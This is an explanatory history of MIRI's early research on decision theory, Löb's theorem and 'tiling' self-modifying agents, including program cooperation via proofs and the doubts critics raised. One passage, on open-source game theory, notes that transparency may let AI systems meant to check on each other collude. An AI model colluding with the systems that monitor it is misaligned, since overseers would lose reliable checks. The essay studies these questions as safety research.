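# Early doubts that decision theory and Löbian logic mattered for building safe AI, 2010–2014

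## What the institute was working on, and who doubted it

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, was a small non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence. From about 2010 to 2014, its researchers worked largely on two abstract subjects. One was decision theory, the study of which action an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The other was an area of mathematical logic concerned with systems that reason about their own reasoning, where a theorem by the logician Martin Löb causes difficulties. The researchers expected both to matter for any AI that could rewrite itself and still be safe. Many people doubted this, including several who thought the danger was real but could not see how the work would ever apply to an actual machine.

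Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, according to Leo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum. A decade later it was still doing several kinds of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011. He noted that it spent around $500,000 a year and that the investor Peter Thiel had provided $250,000 of the past year's income. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Other staff were trying to publish in academic venues, running a fellows programme, or planning an expert panel on subjects such as nutrition. Decision theory and "friendliness theory" were one item among several. The staff called them groundwork for a later project to build a safe AI, which they thought might cost several million dollars a year.

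By early 2013 the institute had given up most of its activities other than research. Singularity University acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the institute agreed as part of the deal to change its name. MIRI (2013) announced the change on 30 January. The rationality training went to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

### Why an AI that rewrites itself seemed to need a theory

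The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean a very capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) described one as a "stably self-improving AI with humane values", and most of the technical work was about how an AI could remain stable as it improved itself.

The institute's researchers usually pictured an AI's goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. An AI of this kind picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is if the AI takes that action:

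EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Decision theorists broadly accept the expected utility sum but disagree about P(o | a), the probability of an outcome given an action. In causal decision theory, that probability reflects only what the action causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In evidential decision theory, it also reflects what the action is evidence of.

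An AI that can edit its own program uses its current decision rule to choose whether to do so. If another rule is better by that standard, the AI will switch, and whatever the designers had established about the old rule will no longer apply to the AI. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, called a rule reflectively inconsistent when an agent using it would wish for a different one. He wanted a rule that a self-modifying AI would inspect and keep.

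Causal decision theory fails that test on a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. A Predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor put the million in B if it expected the player to take only B, and left B empty otherwise. By the time the player chooses, the contents of both boxes are fixed.

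An evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the Predictor foresaw. If the Predictor is right nine times in ten, taking only B is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 to this agent, and taking both boxes is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. It takes only B, and would do so with any Predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. A causal agent reasons that B is already full or empty. For any probability q that B is full, taking only B is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. So it takes both, and nine times in ten it gets only $1,000.

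Philosophers have argued for decades about who is right. Yudkowsky was interested in what the causal agent would do the day before the game. Until the Predictor has made its forecast, rewriting the agent's code so that it takes only B will *cause* the million to be there. Under causal decision theory, the rewrite is worth about $1,000,000 and leaving the code alone about $1,000, so a causal AI that expects the game will edit itself to stop following causal decision theory.

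He granted that some puzzles are rigged. If a superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks between boxes by alphabetical order, the agent would do well to adopt that silly rule for the occasion, and this is no mark against the rule it had before. Yudkowsky therefore held a puzzle against an agent only where the payoff depends on what the agent decides, whatever procedure led it there. Newcomb's problem meets that condition, he argued. (Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the Predictor simply pays people for being irrational.)

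Evidential agents choose badly in other cases. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses that are often fatal, though gum offers some protection. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing is the better choice either way, but an evidential agent refuses the gum because wanting to chew it would be evidence that it has the gene.

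On this account, an AI that uses causal decision theory has a reason to change its decision rule only if it expects to encounter predictors.

The institute's second worry about rewriting was how an AI could be confident in its new version. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argued that testing a rewritten program on sample problems leaves some chance of a fatal mistake. If each rewrite carries an independent risk, the total risk grows with every rewrite. For example, an AI with a one-in-a-thousand risk of corrupting its goals at each of a thousand rewrites would get through them all only about 37 per cent of the time.

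Formal proofs do not become less reliable in this way, however many are needed. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a simple program can check it line by line. If the axioms are true, the conclusion is true. Yudkowsky's claim for proof was fairly narrow. It covered certain kinds of rewriting, at early stages, inside the predictable environment of a computer chip, and above all changes that could damage the way the AI represents its goals. Even there, the plan ran into what the institute called the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent that acts only on proofs cannot, by the obvious route, approve a successor that reasons in the same formal system as itself.

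### From forum posts to a research agenda

Much of the early work appeared on Less Wrong, a web forum Yudkowsky had started, where people around the institute did most of their arguing.

- 13 August 2009: Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, put the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm with access to its own source code. What follows if that code, given this input, returns one answer and not another? Dai's reply took in every program that runs the code or a logical equivalent of it, including any program that a predictor might use to simulate the AI. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory, because the agent does not first revise its probabilities in the light of what it has seen.
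- 19 August 2009: Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarised his own proposal, in which an agent chooses as though it settled the output of its computation wherever that computation runs. He used the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second displays, although no signal has passed between them. An accurate Predictor's forecast is tied to the player's choice in much the same way.
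- 2010: the institute published Yudkowsky's full report on timeless decision theory, more than a hundred pages long. An agent of this kind takes only box B and also chews the gum.
- 11–18 November 2012: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász held what the institute later counted as its first research workshop. According to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), they found a way for a logic that deals in probabilities to escape several classical paradoxes of self-reference, and hoped that something similar might get round Löb's theorem. The same newsletter called decision theory "a major focus" of the research agenda.
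- April 2013: MIRI announced that it would cut back on public outreach and put Friendly AI mathematics first. A second workshop, with twelve participants, was under way.
- June 2013: Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released a draft of the tiling agents paper, on agents that can approve successors of their own kind without limit. The draft offered partial ways round the Löbian obstacle and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge a rewrite.
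- 23 December 2014: with MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) the institute released a programme by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in which decision theory and self-trust were two topics out of six.

MIRI's decision in April 2013 to focus on mathematics did the most to determine what outsiders would argue about. MIRI divided the open questions about Friendly AI into "philosophy problems", which were too confused to state clearly, and "math problems", such as the Löbian obstacle. How to work out what people value, surely the more obvious worry for someone new to the subject, was among the philosophy problems. MIRI chose mathematics for 2013 because good philosophical work was hard to buy and because mathematicians will take up a clearly stated problem whether or not they care about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of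 MIRI posting it. MIRI's reasons were sensible ones for picking a problem that people can make progress on, but they don't show that the problem matters much to the safety of a real system. In its strategy post, MIRI said little about that beyond hoping that the philosophy problems would in time become math problems too.

### The doubters

Karnofsky, of GiveWell, which advises donors on where their money does most good, wrote in *Singularity Summit* (June 2010) that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. The following February he told its staff that his intuition was that their specific work would not help. He added that he knew little about AI and was relying mostly on the behaviour of people who ought to know better, most of whom ignored the institute or disagreed with it. The staff responded by citing people in their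 favour, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had not found one. Neither side's list of names is strong evidence about decision theory or logic.

People trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking, doubted that anyone could work out a theory of its safety before there were systems to study. Mathematicians questioned whether a proof about an idealised agent establishes anything about a physical computer. People in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, doubted that proof was the right standard of safety at all. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, pressed these doubts at a meeting in October 2013. According to the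 transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that the three of them often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was.

Some people in the institute's own circle were also sceptical. When the tiling agents draft appeared on Less Wrong, one commenter thanked Yudkowsky for spreading rationality and building a community, but argued that doing more of this would probably reduce the risk from AI more than work on Löb's theorem would.

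Many of these objections were to Friendly AI theory as a whole, and only some named decision theory or Löb's theorem. Karnofsky's complaints of 2010 and 2011 were mostly about the team, its lack of impressive achievements, and projects that get no correction from short-term results. They would have applied just as well if the institute had worked on a different theory. The commenter on the tiling draft objected to one mathematical model. If an AI turned out to be safe without proving anything about its successors, that would be strong evidence against the Löbian work but very little evidence about whether Karnofsky had judged the team correctly.

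## Löb's theorem and agents that act on proofs

The institute's plan for an AI that could safely rewrite itself depended on formal proof, but a formal system is limited in what it can prove about its own reliability. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms are about the whole numbers. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a number can encode a proof in PA, since a proof is a finite string of symbols. The claim that PA proves some sentence φ then becomes the claim that some number encodes a proof of φ. PA can express this claim, which logicians write as □φ.

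### What Löb proved

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any formal system T that includes PA and any sentence φ,

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The arrow means "if … then", and □ refers here to proofs in T itself.

The sentence □φ → φ means "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". People who use PA believe this about every φ, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove it only for those φ that PA can already prove. For example, nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. PA can prove "if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so the theorem implies that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that this is Gödel's second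 incompleteness theorem.

The proof is short. It uses three facts about provability in T:

- If T proves a sentence A, then T proves □A, because T can check the proof.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves □A → □□A. In other words, T can prove in general that it can check its own proofs.

The proof also uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, constructed by Gödel's methods. T can prove that ψ is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", or in symbols ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

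1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. Putting boxes around the parts, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. T also proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By the assumption of the theorem, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. T can check that proof, so T proves □ψ.
7. T now has both □ψ and □ψ → φ, so it proves φ.

What φ happens to be about makes no difference to any of these steps.

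### An agent that cannot approve its successor

Suppose an AI called A runs a power station, and its goal G is that the reactor never overheats. A is a proof-based agent. It takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of b → G, meaning "if the agent does b, the reactor never overheats". If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which its designers have made safe.

A now considers building a successor, A′, that uses the same rule and the same system T but searches for proofs much faster. It seems that A should approve, since A′ will apply the same standard, but A runs into difficulty when it looks for the proof that its own rule requires.

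1. A may build A′ only after finding a proof in T of "if A builds A′, then G".
2. A can read the code of A′, so T proves that A′ will do b only if □(b → G).
3. To get from there to G, A needs T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. A does not know which action A′ will choose, so it needs this for every b open to A′.
5. By Löb's theorem, T would then already prove b → G for every b, including "withdraw all the control rods".

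So A can approve A′ in this way only if T proves that every possible action is safe, in which case A's rule permits any action. To have this assurance for all sentences, not only those about actions, an agent would need T to prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which a consistent T cannot do. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

A could check the actions of A′ one at a time instead of approving them all in advance. If A′ handed over a finished proof of b → G, A could check it line by line and would then have its own proof in T that b is safe. No theorem prevents this, but an agent that checks every step its successor takes gains little from having a faster successor, and if A has stopped running after the rewrite it can't check anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict, which they called the Vingean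 principle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their draft, similarly argued that approving one particular judgement is easier than giving a second agent general permission to act, because general permission requires the first agent to affirm every judgement the second might make. The paper adds that the agent cannot even affirm that the reasoning it uses *before* the rewrite is sound.

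The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applied the same derivation to formal logics of knowledge and belief, reading □φ as "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". Several standard logics, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency. According to its conclusion, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of the logics that become inconsistent in this way.

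### Descending trust

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but a stronger system can still prove that a weaker one is reliable. In one such series of systems, T0 is PA, and T1 adds to T0, for each sentence φ, the axiom that if T0 proves φ, then φ. T2 extends T1 in the same way, and T3 extends T2.

An agent that reasons in T3 can approve a successor that reasons in T2. Its proof must get from "T2 proves b → G" to b → G, and T3 has an axiom allowing that step for every b. For the same reason, the T2 agent can approve a T1 agent, and the T1 agent can approve a T0 agent. The T0 agent can't approve a successor that reasons in T0 or anything stronger. An AI that starts in T3 can therefore rewrite itself only three times.

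An agent that will rewrite itself more times must start with a higher-numbered system. A thousand rewrites need T1000, and one a day for ten years needs roughly T3650. These systems are not hard to write down, so a large enough number looks workable if the designers know how many times the machine will rewrite itself. But each new version can prove strictly less than the version that built it, which is the reverse of what one would hope for from an AI that is improving itself. Starting with a system that contains all of T0, T1, T2 and so on does not help either. An agent with that system can approve a successor that uses any one of them, such as T1000 or T1,000,000, but it has to choose one at the first rewrite, and after that only a finite number of rewrites remain.

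### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem helped the same group in its work on cooperation. That work used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

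In the 1980s several game theorists studied games whose players are programs that can read each other's source code. One solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma in this setting is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, but it defects if the opponent's code differs at all from its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two copies that defect against each other because they differ by a comment in the code.

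Barasz and colleagues instead studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It is harder to see what FairBot does against another FairBot, because each program searches for a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on a proof about the first. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with how they work, and mutual defection seems to be as well.

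In fact they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found the result first, and the 2014 paper reproduced his proof. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". It is clear from the code that a proof of A makes the second program cooperate, so PA proves □A → B. For the same reason it proves □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so PA proves

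□(A and B) → (A and B).

This has the form that Löb's theorem requires. PA therefore proves "A and B", both programs find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

The theorem has opposite effects in the two problems because □φ → φ needs a different justification in each. FairBot cooperates because it finds a proof, so a proof of cooperation causes cooperation, and PA can prove this from the program. In the power station problem, a proof that the reactor is safe does not make it safe. The step from □(b → G) to b → G therefore depends on trusting that whatever T proves is true, which T cannot prove about itself.

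FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up a point it could have gained by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates if both PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it *and* PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and cannot be exploited. The second condition needs the added axiom because FairBot defects against a constant defector only when it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

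Programs can cooperate in this way even if they are written in different languages and, in some cases, use different formal systems. Two of the authors also wrote a program to check the results. The paper does not identify a best program to submit, and it describes several obstacles to defining one usefully. Its authors considered the exchange of source code analogous to Newcomb's problem, since each player's choice bears on the other's prediction of it. The paper thus connected the institute's work on logic with its work on decision theory.

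### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contained two constructions that go beyond descending trust. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each yields an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that activating the next is right, and no agent reasons in a system weaker than some fixed level.

A sequence of this sort can rest on the assumption that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians believe. Let U1, U2, U3 and so on be formal systems, each consisting of PA and one extra axiom. The extra axiom of U5 is that if no number up to 5 encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then U6 is consistent. An agent that reasons in U5 checks the numbers up to 5, finds no such proof, and concludes that U6 is consistent. Its successor, which reasons in U6, checks the numbers up to 6 and concludes that U7 is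 consistent, and so on forever. Consistency is all the agent needs for a goal like "the reactor never overheats". If U6 proved that the reactor never overheats, but it did overheat at some definite moment, U6 could also prove this by calculation and would therefore be inconsistent.

The construction works only if no agent in the sequence can prove in general that ZFC is consistent. If the agents' proof systems could prove this, each would also prove that all the later ones are consistent, and an argument much like Löb's shows that they would then all be inconsistent. The agents must therefore lack a belief that their designers rely on, which is uncomfortable if the goal is to build something that can inspect its own foundations and be satisfied with them.

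The other construction is called parametric polymorphism. It adds to the language a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. It also adds a rule that if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, the same statement holds for κ − 1. The agent's goal becomes "the reactor does not overheat in the next κ steps". If the successor will act only on proofs that the reactor is safe for κ steps, the rule lets the parent conclude that the reactor will be safe for κ − 1 steps once the successor takes over. Building the successor takes one more step, which the parent checks directly, for a total of κ. The parent has then met its own standard, and the successor can in turn do the same using the same system.

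Someone outside the system can see that the new rule is sound. If κ is 0, the rule does nothing. If κ is 1, it relies only on what holds at 0, and so on upwards, so the theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. But the agent itself proves only that the reactor will be safe for κ steps, not that it will be safe for ever. People outside the system have to add that κ could be as large as they like.

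A commenter on the Less Wrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* suspected that the chain of agents must be finite, because some agent far along it would discover that κ was smaller than the number of steps already taken. The reply was that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build another of its kind.

According to the same discussion, all these constructions are limited to satisficers, agents that accept any action that provably meets a goal. The next step up is a "meliorizer", which starts from a fallback plan and switches only to something it can prove better, but it has problems of its own. A true maximiser, which finds the best strategy there is, was dismissed in the discussion as untenable. An agent with a utility function, which is what the institute pictured, would need to be somewhere between a meliorizer and a maximiser.

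A cruder remedy is to forbid the AI to change its reasoning code. *Paradoxes of rational agency* acknowledges that a solution might amount to such a restriction. The AI could then make itself faster but never improve its logic.

### Probability in place of proof

The four researchers at the November 2012 workshop tried giving up certainty. They started from Alfred Tarski's 1930s theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate "true" that applies correctly to all its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it weren't.

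MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) sets out the usual responses. One can talk about the truth of sentences only in a separate, richer language. Or one can allow that some sentences are neither true nor false, but then there is no limit on how many sentences fall into the gap, and for a system that reasons about itself these include many that matter. The four authors replaced truth with a probability function P, which the language can mention and which assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. They asked that P satisfy a reflection property. For any sentence φ and numbers a and b,

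if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

That is, the system is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, but not exactly.

The scheme works because the system has only approximate information about its own probabilities. Consider a sentence L that amounts to "P(L) is less than 0.5". If P(L) were 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(L) is less than 0.5", and therefore to L, which contradicts P(L) being 0.3. If P(L) were 0.8, the system would assign that statement probability 0, and P(L) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. If the system had the exact value 0.5, it would also have to assign L probability 0. But it can consistently assign L probability 0.5 if it is certain only that P(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every narrower margin, because this leaves open whether P(L) is below 0.5.

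A fixed-point theorem proves that such a P exists but gives no practical way of computing it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the framework as computationally infeasible. The result concerns what a system can consistently believe about itself *now*, and it includes no agent that approves a successor. In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which seemed to open a way past the obstacle. According to *Understanding Trust*, he did not show that any probabilistic agent would approve its successors.

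### How long the proofs have to be

FairBot as first defined may search forever, since PA has infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues wrote that their theorems would also hold for programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length, if that length was large enough, because logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch worked this out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem*. He showed that two copies of a FairBot that checks only proofs of at most k symbols cooperate if k is large enough.

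Nobody seems to know how large k must be for the programs to cooperate. Levine lists this among his open problems, asking how much longer the proof of φ has to be than the proof of □φ → φ from which Löb's theorem derives it. If the growth is bounded by a polynomial, one could work out a budget for a real program. At present, Critch's theorem establishes only that cooperation is possible in principle. Levine adds that someone still has to establish one of the theorem's conditions for any specific proof system. As a first step, he suggests taking two particular programs and a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

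In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) fully specified a proof system and rewrote this part of the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also settled a match that earlier work had left open, between a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate and one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Where a result depends on an unanswered question about the length of proofs, they state that dependence in the theorem.

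They then dropped the assumption that each program can read all of the other's code. Instead, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, which may identify the opponent exactly or leave it quite unknown. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that could last and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs spread through a population. The researchers consider this as much a danger as a benefit, since the programs might be AI systems that are supposed to check on each other.

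### Logical induction and after

The most substantial later result on self-trust also came from MIRI. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. The sentences can be about arithmetic, the output of a long computation, or the algorithm's own probabilities. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for revising probabilities by computation alone, because it treats every logical consequence of what one knows as already known.

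"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A sentence is like a share that pays $1 if it turns out to be true, while a slow process in the background keeps proving new theorems. Roughly, the prices must not allow unlimited profits to any trader who uses an efficient strategy and can lose only a limited amount. Suppose the market keeps pricing sentences such as "the nth decimal digit of π is 7" at 30 cents. As far as anyone can tell, about one in ten of these is true, so a trader could get steadily richer by selling them all. The requirement rules this out, so the prices have to approach 10 cents long before anyone computes the digits.

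A logical inductor, meaning any algorithm that meets the requirement, comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. It can handle self-referring sentences like L by giving them probabilities very close to the troublesome value, without ever knowing those probabilities exactly. Its beliefs about its *future* beliefs are what bear on the Löbian obstacle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, describes how a reasoner could give φ a probability of 0.5 now, and expect its later probability to average 0.5, while believing that its later self would be wrong whenever it became confident. Such a reasoner is coherent in one sense but does not trust itself. Logical inductors don't behave like this. Roughly, if an inductor supposes that its later self will give φ a probability above 90 per cent, then on that supposition it gives φ about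 90 per cent or more itself.

This is the closest probabilistic analogue of □φ → φ, and a logical inductor has it for its own later reasoning without becoming inconsistent. The inductor escapes Löb's theorem because it has only approximate access to its later beliefs, and because the guarantee allows errors that shrink over time. Its trust in the underlying proof process is also limited. It comes to believe that the process will not produce a contradiction within any particular length of time it can specify, which is weaker than believing that the process never will.

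This is a partial answer for the power station. The guarantees hold in the long run, and Demski and colleagues observe that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An inductor also has beliefs but no rule for choosing actions. The obstacle arose for an agent deciding whether to build another agent, so a theorem about decisions was still missing.

In 2025, Demski and colleagues asked when an agent that maximises expected utility by updateless decision theory would prefer to modify itself. Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its complete plan at once, specifying an action for every possible observation. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They found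 this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation, so there is no later version of itself that it needs to trust.

An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, the agent presses a green or a red button, forgets having done so, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability q, then green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below a third. Agents in that position would have reason to rewrite themselves. Demski and colleagues therefore had to assume that such failures don't happen, and their simplest theorem for these agents follows almost directly from that assumption.

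Their best version replaces it with five narrower assumptions and satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent knows what rule its later choices will follow but not what those choices will be. One of the five is still very strong, since it requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it had already made that choice. In their analogy, this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. Another assumption allows each rewrite to change only the agent's response to a single observation.

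The natural next step would be to replace the agent's idealised probabilities with something like logical induction, but that is hard to combine with updateless decision theory. The theory has the agent act as its earliest self would have wished, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. Also, at any moment an inductor has priced only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is longer than any sentence it has priced, so the inductor cannot yet assign probabilities to its own possible future states of belief. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with this. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier worked out a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, but by Demski's own account it was not very good, and it led to no tiling theorem. He and his co-authors now conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough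 for tiling results that are "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

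## Whether a proof about an agent says anything about a real machine

The theorems describe idealized agents. In the power station example, the AI has unlimited time to search for proofs, axioms for everything that matters in its reactor, and a goal that its engineers have formalized without error. A doubter can accept Löb's theorem, and every step from it to the Löbian obstacle, and still ask why the result matters for a real computer running a power station.

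### Four gaps between the agent and a machine

The most obvious omission from the theorems is time. The agent does b only after finding a proof of b → G, where G is the goal that the reactor never overheats. The simplest search checks every string of symbols, shortest first, to see whether it is a proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and a proof about a reactor would be far longer. A controller that searches this way for a few seconds won't find one, so it will do nothing. Its designers made doing nothing safe, so the station will be useless but safe. An aircraft has no safe way of doing nothing, so its controller would have to act without a proof.

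In a 2005 mailing-list comment included in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself in the age of the universe. Engineers manage it by choosing the intermediate steps and having a machine verify them. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI at least as good as a human mathematician could do the same for its own rewrites. That may be right, but the theory would then apply only to a machine that is already very capable. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either, since Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length.

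The agent's knowledge of the world is a harder problem. If the engineers give it the axiom that the backup pump always starts, it may prove that withdrawing a control rod is safe, but that proof is only as reliable as the pump. If they leave the axiom out, the agent can't exclude a pump failure, so it finds no proof that withdrawing any rod is safe and never generates power. Engineers actually know something like "the pump fails to start about once in a thousand attempts". The agent could instead look for a proof that the chance of overheating is below one in a million, but that proof would depend on someone's estimates of how often the pumps fail.

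The mathematician John Baez raised a version of this worry in an interview with Yudkowsky, conducted in autumn 2010 and published in 2011. He asked how a machine could learn really new things without risking spectacular mistakes. Yudkowsky answered that it could be cautious in the outside world and exact inside its own processor. Although it could not prove theorems about the world without highly questionable assumptions, it could prove that its rewritten program still handled probabilities correctly and used the same utility function. If such an AI made a mistake about the world, it would keep its goals and correct its beliefs, so the mistake would be survivable unless it wiped out everything at once. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an AI that accidentally changed its own goals, which would no longer want to change them back.

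Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to the crude form of the objection, that nobody can prove anything about a messy world. For the power station, it replaces "if A builds A′, the reactor never overheats" with "A′ picks the action that it estimates is least likely to overheat the reactor". A proof of the second claim could be sound however little anyone knows about pumps, but it guarantees much less, since the estimates may be badly wrong. The Löbian results of 2013 concerned agents that prove the first kind of claim, that the goal itself will be met, so Yudkowsky was defending a kind of proof that the institute's formal models did not yet cover.

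*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, posted on Less Wrong in March 2013, described MIRI's scheme for a system that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. One commenter applied the scheme to an agent with two options. Option B always gives 5 points. Option A gives 10 if a certain sentence S is false and nothing if S is true, where S amounts to "the probability of S is less than 0.1". The scheme assigns S a probability of 0.1, so A should be worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 points. But the scheme also lets the agent be certain that it will choose B, and the agent can then believe almost anything about what would follow if it chose A, including that S would probably be true. With that belief, it values A at less than 5 points and chooses B, so its certainty was correct. Another commenter had run into similar trouble and suspected that the scheme was too weak for updateless decision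 theory.

The third gap concerns the goal. For A to approve A′, somebody must have written G as a sentence, and A must be able to find the same sentence in the successor's rule. A controller that learned its job from data usually contains no such sentence. Its designers used a training signal to adjust a great many numbers until it performed well, and A could read all of them without finding anything to compare with G. Even where G is written down, preserving it exactly can be a mistake. If the station's cooling water turns out to be killing fish downstream, a chain of successors that provably preserves G will still take no account of the fish.

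There is still a gap between G and what people mean by a safe power station. "The reactor never overheats" is true if the agent shuts the station for good in midwinter. A longer formula would exclude that case but miss others. A formula can also fail to describe the system at all. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), a computer scientist recalls a colleague whose formula was supposed to express the security of his operating system but was a theorem of set theory. On hearing this, the colleague was not embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula to prove. The original formula was true of any function, so proving it would have shown nothing about the system.

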